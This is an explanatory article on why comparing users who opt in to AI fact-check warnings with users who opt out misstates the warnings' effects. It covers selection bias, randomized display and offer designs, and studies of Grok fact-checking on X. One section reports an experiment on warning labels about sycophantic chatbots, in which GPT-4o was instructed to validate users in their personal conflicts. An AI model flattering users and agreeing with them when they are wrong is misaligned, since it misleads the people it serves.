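# Why comparing users who opt in to AI-generated warnings with users who opt out does not show what the warnings do

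## Optional AI warnings and the effects one can ask about

A warning is a fact check, label or caution that a platform or piece of software attaches to online content. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write one within minutes, and many products show it only to users who ask. The easiest way to study these warnings is an opt-in comparison, which measures the difference between people who opened a warning and people who did not. That difference does not isolate the effect of the warning, because people's reasons for asking (doubt about the claim, political leaning, an argument already under way) also affect what they believe afterwards.

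"The effect of the warning" can also refer to more than one effect. A warning can affect people who seek it out differently from everyone else, and adding a button that lets users request the warning changes different things than showing it on every screen.

### How a warning becomes optional

The simplest optional warning is a button. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the "Double-check response" feature in Google's Gemini as an example of a chatbot supplying evidence in the same window as its answer. In that paper's experiment, participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict on it, the system's certainty and an explanation, and had to click on boxes to reveal the evidence. The experiment used this design partly to record how often people chose to look. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models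 can decrease headline discernment*, likewise let participants choose whether to reveal a fact check by ChatGPT. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones.

Once a user turns on a browser extension or setting, the warnings appear without further clicks. Aletheia, the extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026), uses an LLM to flag false news and explain its verdicts. People who tried it rated it well, especially for helping them understand why a story was flagged. Those ratings measure satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with warnings that don't change their beliefs.

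A third form is a chatbot that users call into a conversation. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reach Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social media platform X. A user can write "@grok" in a post and get a public reply, or click a button on someone else's post and get an explanation in a chat window. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot on X.

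### Who asks Grok and Perplexity, and about which posts

People asking for warnings are unusually easy to observe on X because the replies are public. Grok became available in X threads on March 7, 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how users adopted it as a fact-checking tool, although xAI had not designed it mainly for that purpose.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In February 2026 they put the total at 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Their September 2026 revision lowered the total to 1,555,275, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, quote the revised figure. Fact-checking made up a larger share of Grok's use in other samples. Mei and colleagues found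 it in 21.7% of 41,735 English-language interactions from August to November 2025. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classed 17.8% of 169,137 prompts, in many languages, as requests for verification. The definitions differ, since Mei and colleagues let one interaction fall into several categories and Bobek and colleagues gave each prompt a single label.

Users who request AI fact checks are unrepresentative of the platform's users. Renault and colleagues found that those who request them from Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the pattern reverses for Perplexity. Similarly, when participants chose their own fact-checking chatbot in the second study of *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), the paper linked their choices to earlier evidence that people favor fact checkers who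 confirm what they already think.

Mei and colleagues also collected 31,111 profiles of people who had prompted Grok for any purpose. These were mostly ordinary but active accounts. Half had 184 followers or fewer, and three quarters had posted more than 1,000 times. Users' interests shaped what they wanted from the chatbot. Among users whose profiles centered on political identity or on patriotism and conservatism, about 31% of interactions were attempts to get Grok to back the user's side of an argument, compared with 19.4% in the whole sample.

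Some users tag Grok simply to mock a poster, so a request for verification does not always express doubt. Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the posts from January and February 2026 that used one of a few standard phrases to ask Grok to verify something. They used an LLM to classify whether each request was sincere, and it coded 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

The posts that draw requests are unusual too. Renault and colleagues found that they deal mainly with politics, economics and current events, and that members of both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Posts that draw requests also attract more attention from other fact-checkers. X's users write and rate corrections called Community Notes, and Bobek and colleagues found at least one note on 10% of the posts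 that people had asked Grok to verify, compared with 4.2% of the posts about which people had only asked for information. Anyone who compares posts that received an AI check with posts that did not is therefore also comparing different topics, different authors and different chances of some other correction.

Users who ask Grok for a warning also don't always see one. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. Other users can read a reply they never requested, though few do, since the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 impressions. The users who asked and the users who saw the warning are therefore two overlapping groups on X, and researchers have to specify which one they mean.

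### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Suppose a user comes across a false claim. Statisticians use the term *potential outcomes* for what the user would believe after seeing a warning and what the same user would believe without one. The effect of the warning on that user is the difference between the two. The warning works if the user would accept the claim without it but reject the claim after seeing it. It has no effect if the user would reject the claim either way, even though the platform's records would show that the user opened a warning and then disbelieved the claim.

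Nobody can observe how one person acts at one moment both with and without the warning. A click log records only one of these potential outcomes for each person, and adding more people doesn't fill in the missing ones. So a click log of any size cannot by itself show what a warning does.

Warnings may make some users' beliefs less accurate. In their revised results, Wack and Warren report that Grok's verdict agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time on 188 posts that professionals had rated. The professionals agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so part of the disagreement is due to the posts themselves. Still, a mistaken check can lead a user to believe a false claim or reject a true one. An average effect combines such cases with the successes, so a net drop of four believers might mean that four people stopped believing the claim, or that six stopped and two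 started.

Random assignment recovers the missing outcomes for groups, though never for individuals. A random draw decides who sees the warning, regardless of anybody's politics, suspicions or habits, so in a large sample the two groups contain about the same mix of people. The group without the warning then shows what the warned group would, on average, have believed without it. Chance leaves small differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups grow.

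An experiment can randomize whether the warning appears on a user's screen, or only whether the user gets a button that reveals it. These two designs estimate different effects.

### Four effects in one example

Sort users by what they would do if a platform offered them a warning behind a button. *Choosers* would open it and *decliners* would not. The labels apply to everyone, including people who never get the offer. *Take-up* is the share of users who open the warning when they can. Four averages follow, each with a textbook name or a close relative of one:

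- The *offer effect* is the average change that comes from making the warning available, whether or not people open it (the intention-to-treat effect).
- The *display effect* is the average change that comes from showing the warning to everyone (the average treatment effect).
- The *effect on choosers* is the average change that seeing the warning causes in those who would open it (the effect on the treated).
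- The *effect on decliners* is the average change that seeing the warning would cause in those who would not open it.

In an invented example, a false claim reaches 40 choosers and 60 decliners. Without a warning, 50% of the choosers and 25% of the decliners believe the claim. With a warning, 40% of the choosers and 20% of the decliners believe it.

| Group | Users | Believers if nobody sees the warning | Believers if everybody sees it | Effect of seeing it |
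|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 40 | 20 (50%) | 16 (40%) | −10 points |
| Decliners | 60 | 15 (25%) | 12 (20%) | −5 points |
| All users | 100 | 35 (35%) | 28 (28%) | −7 points |

The effects are in percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. The bottom row gives the display effect: belief falls from 35% to 28%, or 7 points. It is also the average of the two group effects, weighted by the size of each group:

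0.40 × (−10) + 0.60 × (−5) = −7

For the offer effect, suppose the platform adds a button and leaves the rest to the users. The 40 choosers open the warning, and 16 of them believe the claim. The 60 decliners ignore it, and 15 of them believe the claim, just as they would have without a button. That makes 31 believers instead of 35, an offer effect of −4 points. The shortcut is take-up times the effect on choosers:

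0.40 × (−10) = −4

The shortcut assumes that the offer changes outcomes only by leading people to see the warning. This assumption is called the *exclusion condition*. It would fail if just seeing a "check this claim" button made some decliners more suspicious. The offer effect would still be real and useful, but it would no longer equal take-up times the effect on choosers.

Once the button is live, the platform's data contain only two of the group percentages in the table: 40% for the choosers, who saw the warning, and 25% for the decliners, who did not. The 50% and the 20% describe situations that did not occur. An opt-in comparison takes the difference between 40% and 25%, which matches none of the four effects and makes a helpful warning look harmful.

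In the example, the warning works twice as well on choosers as on decliners. Real warnings could show a wider, narrower or reversed gap, and there is some evidence that reactions differ between the kinds of people who ask and those who don't. In a survey experiment with 1,592 U.S. participants, Renault and colleagues found that LLM fact checks made beliefs more accurate overall. But when participants knew which model had written the checks, reactions to Grok's split along party lines, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. Since the people who ask Grok for fact checks lean Republican, the average effect across all participants may be a poor guide to the effect on those users.

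University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) summarizes two online experiments from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles in the U.S. and the U.K. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressive users. Conservatives reacted about the same to both, which leaves open whether AI checks reduced their belief in false news. The effect of switching between human and AI checks would therefore depend on who opens them.

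### Which decision needs which effect

A company deciding whether to add a button needs to know the offer effect. In the example, the button lowers belief by an average of 4 points across all users, and the company can weigh that benefit against the cost of building and running it. Low take-up can make the offer effect tiny even when the warning is good. If only 5 users in 100 opened the warning and it lowered their belief by 10 points, the offer effect would be half a point. The company would then gain more from making the button more visible than from rewriting the warning.

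Deciding whether to show warnings by default requires an estimate of the display effect. Community Notes are shown by default, appearing beneath a post for every reader once enough raters with differing views find them helpful. AI programs now write some of these notes. The online publication Indicator estimated that AI-written notes made up about 18% of all notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. Li and Bakker tested LLM-written notes on the live platform in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Readers see these notes without asking for them, so evidence from people who opt in to warnings is a weak guide to the notes' effects.

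Often the company already has a button and is considering showing warnings by default. The gain from switching is the difference between the display effect and the offer effect, which is 3 points in the example. All of that gain comes from the decliners, so good results among people who click don't measure it.

Which effect is relevant depends on the person using the warning. For someone who is inclined to open it and wonders whether it is worth the time, the relevant effect is the one on choosers, −10 points. For a teacher urging students to use a button they have always ignored, it is the effect on decliners, which is half as large. Both figures are averages, so the effect on a particular reader of a particular claim may differ.

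Who counts as a chooser also depends on how the warning is offered. Suppose a larger button leads 20 of the 60 decliners to open the warning, and they respond as decliners do on average, with a drop of 5 points. Take-up rises to 60%, and the offer effect grows from −4 to −5 points, but the effect on choosers shrinks from −10 to about −8. Two studies of the same warning can therefore report different effects on choosers because their buttons looked different.

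The same person can also be a chooser for one post and a decliner for another. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, which covers nearly three months, 76.8% of the people who called on Grok did so only once, which made them decliners for every other post they read. When users request warnings item by item, it makes more sense to count person-item pairs than to sort people into two fixed groups. Take-up is then the share of pairs in which the person opens the warning.

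## Why comparing people who opt in with people who opt out fails

Only the people who opt in see the warning, but they are also different kinds of people from those who opt out. A short calculation separates these two differences.

Let C₁ be the share of choosers who believe the claim after seeing the warning, and C₀ the share of choosers who would believe it without the warning. Let D₀ be the share of decliners who believe it without the warning. The opt-in comparison measures C₁ − D₀. Subtracting C₀ and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

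C₁ − D₀ = (C₁ − C₀) + (C₀ − D₀)

C₁ − C₀ is the effect on choosers, because it compares the same people with and without the warning. C₀ − D₀ is the *selection bias*, the difference that choosers and decliners would show even if nobody saw a warning. In words:

opt-in difference = effect on choosers + selection bias

In the example with 100 users, C₁ is 40%, C₀ is 50% and D₀ is 25%:

40 − 25 = (40 − 50) + (50 − 25) = −10 + 25 = +15

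People who opted in started out 25 points more inclined to believe the claim than people who opted out, and the warning lowered their belief by only 10 points. The comparison therefore makes the warning appear to raise belief by 15 points.

Because the platform's log does not contain C₀, many different warnings could have produced the same log:

| Choosers who would believe the claim without the warning (C₀) | Effect on choosers | Selection bias | Opt-in difference |
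|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +15 points | 0 | +15 points |
| 40% | 0 | +15 points | +15 points |
| 50% (the example) | −10 points | +25 points | +15 points |
| 80% | −40 points | +55 points | +15 points |

A harmful warning, a useless one and a very good one all fit the data. The comparison gives the warning's effect on choosers only in the top row, where choosers and decliners would have believed the claim equally often without the warning. Random assignment would make the groups alike in this way, but letting people choose rarely does. Even in the top row, the comparison would give the display effect only if decliners would have responded to the warning as choosers did.

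### A larger sample gives a more precise wrong answer

Analysts usually report a margin of error with a difference like this one. The margin describes how far chance alone might move the result if the platform drew another sample of the same kind of users. It shrinks as the sample grows, to one tenth of its width when the sample is 100 times as large.

With 100 users, the example gives a difference of +15 points with a margin of about 19 points either way, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 10,000 users the margin falls to about 2 points, and with a million to about 0.2. An analyst could then correctly and confidently say that belief is between 14.8 and 15.2 points higher among people who opened the warning. The analyst would still be wrong to say that the warning caused the difference, because it lowered belief among those people by 10 points.

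A larger sample does not reduce selection bias, because the bias comes from consistent differences between users who opt in and users who opt out, not from chance. Repeating the study does not expose the error either, since ten opt-in comparisons on the same platform would all share the same bias and so agree with one another.

### Reasons for opening a warning and the bias each one produces

A reason for opening a warning biases the comparison only if it is also correlated with what the user would have believed or shared without the warning. For example, opening a warning because the button is near one's thumb causes no bias unless people who do so also tend to believe or share different things. The direction of the bias depends on the outcome being measured. If people who opt in are more inclined to believe claims in general, the comparison makes warnings on false claims look less effective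 than they are and supportive checks on true claims look more effective.

Some people are more active than others. They open more warnings and share more posts, which biases comparisons of sharing upward. DeVerna and colleagues found that participants were more willing to share headlines whose fact checks they had opened, whether the headlines were true or false. A general readiness to share would produce that pattern even if the fact checks had no effect. DeVerna and colleagues caution that the comparison cannot identify causal effects, because participants were not randomly assigned to open or skip each check. Discernment, the percentage of true headlines shared minus the percentage of false ones, can escape this bias. If active users share 20 percentage points more of both the true and the false headlines, the two increases cancel.

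Doubt usually biases the comparison in the opposite direction. People who suspect that a claim is false have a reason to check it, and fewer of them would have believed it anyway. Suppose that, without a warning, 10% of people who opt in would believe a false claim, compared with 25% of those who opt out, and that the warning has no effect. The platform would wrongly conclude that the warning reduced belief by 15 percentage points. When the claim is true, the same kind of doubt makes an accurate check appear to reduce belief in it.

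But doubt can also bias the comparison upward. A user who half believes a claim has more reason to check it than one who is certain it is false. If the decliners are mainly people who dismissed the claim, the choosers will believe it more often than the decliners do, even after a helpful warning. The 100-user example could be such a case. An evaluator who knows only that doubters click still has to find out whether the people who didn't click had accepted or rejected the claim.

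Other users open a warning hoping to confirm what they already think. Those who believe the claim and want support for it bias the comparison upward, and those who want arguments against it bias the comparison downward. Mei and colleagues found that many people ask Grok to back their side of an argument. Both kinds of user may appear in the same thread. People who want to catch the AI making a mistake split in a similar way. Some believe the claim and expect the AI to deny it wrongly, while others know it is false and want to see whether the AI says it is true. Members of either group may also pay little attention to the verdict. That would shrink the effect on choosers, which is separate from selection bias.

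The wording of a request seldom reveals which of these motives is behind it. When Wack and Warren had an LLM classify requests to Grok, they warned it that the query is almost always a bare "is this true?" and gives no clue to the user's stance. The LLM had to judge the stance mainly by comparing the query with the post above it. A log of requests without the posts would not distinguish users who doubt the post from users who support it or are setting a trap.

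Trust in AI affects both parts of the identity. People who trust AI are probably more willing to open an AI-generated warning and to accept its verdict, so trust may strengthen the warning's effect on people who opt in. Trust also biases the comparison if people who trust AI tend to believe or share more of what they see. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, participants with positive attitudes toward AI who opened the fact checks were more likely to share the headlines, whatever the verdict. The link with belief was less clear. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the bias is upward for sharing, but its direction for belief is uncertain.

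Finally, people check some items more than others. On X, users can ask Grok about a post or formally request a Community Note on it. Bobek and colleagues counted the note requests on 69,157 posts that someone had asked Grok about. Only 7,745 of the posts (11.2%) received any, but those received 70,815 requests, an average of about nine each. This clustering suggests that many users were reacting to the same features of a post or to the size of its audience.

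The direction of this bias depends on the features of the posts people check. People check dubious-looking posts more often and would believe them less even without a warning, which biases the estimated effect on belief downward. They also check popular posts more often, and those posts would be shared more anyway, which biases the estimated effect on sharing upward. Some checked posts also carry a Community Note, and an analyst using the opt-in comparison will attribute the note's effect to the AI warning. If the analyst pools true and false items and people open warnings more often on false ones, belief will be lower for the opened items because fewer people believe false claims. DeVerna and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference in how often participants opened checks on true and false headlines.

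All of these reasons affect the comparison at once, and an evaluator sees only their combined effect. An upward bias from people seeking confirmation may cancel a downward bias from doubters, or it may cancel the effect of the warning. So finding no difference between people who opt in and people who opt out does not show that the warning had no effect.

### One choice per user or one choice per item

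When the user chooses only once, through a browser extension or an account setting, the bias comes from lasting differences between people, such as their politics, their trust in AI and how much they share. Features of individual items matter less, because the user does not make a separate choice for each one. They can still matter if people who opt in have different posts in their feeds from people who opt out.

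When each item has its own button for opening a warning, users choose separately for each item. The comparison is then affected by differences between items and changes in the user's state of mind, as well as by differences between people. A user may open a warning on a surprising claim about medicine and skip one on a familiar claim about football, but would have been more likely to believe one claim than the other even without the warnings.

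The button's design doesn't determine which kind of difference dominates. DeVerna and colleagues let participants choose separately for each of 40 headlines whether to open the check. Participants opened slightly more than half of the checks on average, but few were close to that average. About 52% opened more than half, and this group opened an average of 36.7 of the 40. The rest opened an average of 7.5.

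These averages imply that the frequent openers supplied about 84% of the opened person-item pairs, while the other participants supplied about 90% of the unopened ones. Comparing opened with unopened checks in this experiment therefore mostly means comparing two sets of people, even though every participant made 40 choices. Five hundred such participants make 20,000 choices, but an analyst who treats these as unrelated observations will report a margin of error that is too small.

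On X, by contrast, most of the people in Bobek and colleagues' sample asked Grok about a post only once. Comparing that post with the others they read would hold the person constant, but it would not account for differences between the posts or between the moments when they read them.

### Heart patients who took their placebo

Selection bias is usually impossible to observe directly, because it is mixed in with the effect of the treatment. A placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, offers a way to observe it. If the pill does nothing, any difference between people who take it and people who don't must come from something else.

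Between 1966 and 1969, the Coronary Drug Project, a U.S. trial, enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reports that 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group died within five years, a difference that chance could easily explain.

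*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their prescribed pills. In 1980, the trial's investigators looked at whether clofibrate had worked for the men who did take it. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, 15.0% of the men in the clofibrate group who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. Anyone who saw only those two figures might have concluded that clofibrate cut the death rate by almost 10 percentage points.

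The investigators then made the same comparison in the placebo group:

| Group | Deaths among men who took at least 80% of their pills | Deaths among men who took less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | −9.6 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | −13.1 points |

The placebo figures come from 1,813 faithful patients and 882 others, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is also implausible that taking inactive capsules prevented one death for every eight men. In the identity, the effect on choosers is therefore about zero and the selection bias is about −13 points. This reasoning would be weaker for an outcome such as pain, which a placebo can plausibly change.

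The men who took their pills differed from the others in health and habits. Murray and Hernán found that low adherence was more common among men who had heart failure or angina, smoked, or had skipped pills before. The way the investigators recorded adherence added to the difference between the groups. In 1980 they counted a missed clinic visit as 0% adherence, but men close to death were more likely to miss visits, so some dying men were recorded as having stopped taking their pills. A warning study could make a similar mistake by recording "did not open" for every user whose data are missing.

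The 1980 investigators also adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, but a gap of 9.4 points remained. For decades, statistics teachers used this result as a warning that such corrections fail. Later analyses make correction look less hopeless. When Murray and Hernán changed the treatment of missed visits and used the health records that clinics had collected throughout the trial, the gap fell to 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, then tried several more detailed models and obtained gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points, though with wide margins of error. These corrections drew on examinations every four months for five years, and a platform seldom has comparable data to help explain why somebody clicked on a warning.

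Other trials have found the same pattern. The James Lind Library also describes the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, in which 5.1% of the patients who regularly took their placebo died, compared with 22.0% of those who did not. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo had better outcomes even for car accidents and accidents at work. Careful people may both take their pills and drive carefully, which would make any pill appear to prevent collisions.

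### Employees who joined a wellness program

The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study more closely resembles a platform with an optional warning, because the researchers offered a real service that people could accept or decline. The researchers also had records of how the same people behaved before the offer.

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports an experiment with a wellness program that the researchers designed for employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The program consisted of health screening, an online health questionnaire and activities such as fitness classes. The researchers invited 12,459 employees to enroll in the study, and 4,834 did. They randomly assigned 3,300 of these employees to receive an offer to join the program, with paid time off and cash rewards, and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not join.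 The joiners are the 56% of employees with an offer who completed the screening and the questionnaire in the first year.

The design let Jones and colleagues analyze the same program in two ways. Among employees offered the program, they compared those who joined with those who didn't, as in an opt-in comparison. They also compared everyone offered the program with the control group, then divided the difference by the share who joined to estimate the effect on joiners.

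| Outcome | Joiners minus non-joiners, before the program | Joiners minus non-joiners, first year | Effect on joiners, from random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$115 | −$137 | +$18 |
| Visits to the campus gym per year | +2.2 | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| Took part in a local running event | +8.9 points | +5.9 points | +0.3 points |
| Left the university | not applicable | −8.0 points | −2.2 points |

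Random assignment produced no estimate reliably different from zero for medical spending, exercise or job retention. Comparing joiners with non-joiners makes the program look very successful, because joiners had lower medical bills, exercised more and were more likely to stay in their jobs. Joiners spent $137 a month less on medical care, which is the sum of an estimated program effect of +$18 and selection bias of −$155. Selection bias therefore accounts for more than the whole apparent saving. Most of that bias existed before the program began, when future joiners were already spending $115 a month less than future non-joiners.

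Medical bills vary so much from person to person that the estimate of +$18 has a margin of error of about $155 either way. To compare the two methods more precisely, Jones and colleagues adjusted for earlier spending, survey answers and other characteristics. Joiners still appeared to save $104 a month. The estimate from random assignment was an increase of $52, which was not reliably different from zero, and its 99% confidence interval excluded a saving as large as $104. Even with unusually rich data about the employees, the opt-in comparison showed an apparent benefit that was absent from the experimental results.

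The figures on leaving show how an outcome can affect the choice to join. An employee who quit within a few weeks of the offer had little chance to complete the screening and would count as a non-joiner, so part of the 8-point gap may not be an effect of the program. Similarly, a user who closes a page after two seconds neither opens the warning nor shares the post. Such visits make opening and sharing look connected in the log.

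Earlier research on wellness programs relied heavily on comparing participants with non-participants. In a newer study by Jones and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals ruled out 94 of 112 earlier estimates of effects on medical spending and absence from work. Selection bias cannot fully explain this disagreement, because the intervals also ruled out 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomized trials. Jones and colleagues also found signs that studies were harder to publish if they showed no significant benefit.

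Joiners also differed from non-joiners in ways other than being healthier. Before the program, they were less likely to have very high medical bills, but also less likely to have none. People with moderate bills were the most likely to join, much as a user who is unsure about a claim may be more likely to check it than one who firmly accepts or rejects it. Joiners had also been 5.8 percentage points less likely to work 50 or more hours a week before the program. Comparing the working hours of joiners and non-joiners could therefore have made the program look bad for productivity, even though comparing the same employees' medical bills made it look good for health.

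## Randomly assigning the display or the offer

An experiment can estimate what share of the users who choose warnings would believe the claim without one, which the platform's log doesn't show. In a *display design*, researchers randomly choose who sees the warning. In an *offer design*, they randomly choose who gets a button, prompt or setting for seeing it, and those users decide whether to look.

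### Letting chance decide who sees the warning

Suppose the platform in the 100-user example has many more users of the same kind and shows the warning to only a random half of them. Belief is 28% in the half that sees it and 35% in the other half, so the display effect is −7 percentage points. Since nobody chose whether to see the warning, people's reasons for opting in or out cannot distort the result.

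In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this design to test warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behavior as justified. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four chat windows. One had no banner, and one had a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth added that this harms relationships and well-being. The wording was fixed, and the banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

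The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals slightly, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how much participants felt they were in the right in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends.

The paper's title states that last finding more firmly than the data allow. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest that mattered, and that they would conclude a warning did not work only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. Of the four results for the explicit warnings, only the fourth banner's effect on willingness to make amends meets that criterion. The other three are compatible with either no effect or a small but worthwhile one.

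*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Participants talked with an LLM that was trying to change their political views. Beforehand, a random group read a short warning that LLMs can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side the LLM would argue for. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

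Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people can still drop out. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who got the general warning and 11.6% of those who were also told the LLM's side. If a warning drives away the people it annoys, those who remain are partly self-selected, which brings back selection bias. Chance could explain the differences in this experiment, though the result for the more specific warning was borderline. Leaving out the group that got the more specific warning changed the estimated reduction from 48% to 46%.

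### What forced display can and cannot answer

An experiment that randomly assigns the display measures how much outcomes change, on average, when everyone sees the warning. This average includes people who would decline the warning, whom a study of voluntary users misses, and estimating it requires no theory about why people opt in or out. With a suitable sample, the estimate can apply to a whole country. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article to 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. For a random half, the article ended with a label saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but did not detectably change support for the policy the article described. They ran the experiment in mid-2024,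 when many participants had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may be different now.

People may not read a warning that is displayed to them. Someone taking a paid survey has little else to look at, but someone scrolling through a feed can skip the warning or turn it off, so the same warning may have a smaller effect on a real platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a more realistic version of the design, in which volunteers install a browser plugin that randomly adds or omits warning labels in their own social media feeds. The volunteers see real posts and can scroll past them, but the results cover only people who are willing to install the plugin.

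Researchers also can't infer what a button would do from the effect of the display. The −7 points in the example could come entirely from choosers, whose belief would then fall by 17.5 points, or entirely from decliners, whose belief would fall by about 11.7. Replacing the display with a button would preserve the whole benefit in the first case and none of it in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to learn who would have opened the warning, for instance by asking participants before assigning them to groups.

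### Letting chance decide who gets the offer

In an offer design, the platform gives the button to a random half of its users. Belief is 31% in that half and 35% in the half without the button, so the offer effect is −4 points. To get this figure, the analyst must count all users in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who never clicked.

Dropping the people who ignored the button because they did not receive the warning makes the comparison no longer random. It removes them from the offered group but leaves people who would have ignored the button in the other group. In the example, 40% of the choosers in the offered group believe the claim, compared with 35% of everyone in the other group, so the warning would appear to raise belief by 5 percentage points. *Don't Drop Noncompliers*, a conference abstract, describes a case in which dropping uncooperative participants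 produced statistically significant findings that were absent when the analysis included everyone.

The experiment can still reveal the effect on choosers. Since the offer effect is take-up times the effect on choosers, dividing it by take-up gives:

effect on choosers = offer effect ÷ take-up = −4 ÷ 0.40 = −10 points

The same result follows from working out how many choosers would believe the claim without the warning. The group without the button also contains 40% choosers and 60% decliners, and 35% of that group believe the claim. In the offered group, 25% of decliners, who don't see the warning, believe it. Decliners therefore account for 0.60 × 25 = 15 of the 35 points in the group without the button, and choosers account for the other 20. Since choosers make up 40% of that group, 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50% of them would believe the claim without the warning, compared with 40% who believe it with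 the warning.

In *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, Bloom (1984) addressed the same problem in social programs, where some people who are given a place never turn up. The U.S. Department of Labor (2017) calls this way of rescaling the offer effect the Bloom method. It gives the simplest *instrumental-variable estimate*. The instrument is the random offer, which changes who sees the warning but does not depend on anyone's beliefs or habits.

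### The assumptions behind the division

First, users must receive the offer at random. An evaluator who controls the button can arrange this. If the platform instead gives the button to its most active users first, the groups differ before anyone clicks.

Second, people without the offer must have no other way to see the warning. They might paste the claim into a chatbot or see someone else's screenshot. Suppose 10 of every 100 users in the group without the button are choosers who find the warning anyway. Belief in that group falls from 35% to 34%, the measured offer effect shrinks to −3 points, and dividing by 0.40 gives −7.5 instead of −10. An evaluator who can measure how many users find the warning this way should divide by the difference in take-up between the groups, which is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. This gives −10 again, but the result now describes only the choosers who would not have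 found the warning without the offer.

The third assumption, the exclusion condition, is that the offer changes outcomes only by leading people to see the warning. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) emphasizes that random assignment does not justify this condition, so researchers must argue for it case by case. *Labour by Design* (2022) illustrates how it can fail. Economists used the U.S. draft lottery, which helped decide who had to serve in the military, to estimate how service affected later earnings. If some men with unlucky numbers left the country to avoid the draft, and leaving changed their earnings, the lottery affected their earnings even though they never served.

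Some fact-check experiments let researchers test whether a button affects people who never press it. If the button alone lowers belief among decliners by 2 points, the offer effect becomes −4 + 0.60 × (−2) = −5.2 points, and dividing by 0.40 gives −13. This overstates the warning's effect on choosers by 3 points because it includes the decliners' reaction.

Measuring take-up carelessly causes a similar error. In *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998) showed that when people leave a program after receiving part of it, counting them as untreated typically violates the assumption behind the division. A platform would make this mistake if it counted a warning as opened only when the user kept it open for ten seconds. Someone who read "False" in the first line and immediately closed the warning would be counted as having declined it, despite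 having learned the verdict.

### Whom the estimate describes and how precise it is

Dividing by take-up gives the effect on people who open this warning when it is behind this button. It does not show how decliners would react, because no decliner in either group saw the warning. Spotify's guide to such experiments, *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing*, points out that if only 5% of users respond to the offer, the estimate does not measure the effect on the other 95%. The 5% are also hard to identify, because the evaluator can see who clicked in the offered group but cannot tell who would have clicked in the other group.

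Low take-up also makes the estimate imprecise, because dividing the offer effect by the take-up rate enlarges the margin of error too. Suppose 10,000 users take part and half of them get the button. The offer effect then has a margin of about 1.8 points either way. If 40% of those with the button click it, the estimated effect on them is −10 points, with a margin of about 4.6. If only 5% click and the effect on them is the same, the offer effect is just −0.5 points, and dividing its margin by 0.05 gives a margin of about 37 points around the estimate of −10. The experiment then could not show whether the warning was very helpful or harmful.

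### AI advice that people could consult or ignore

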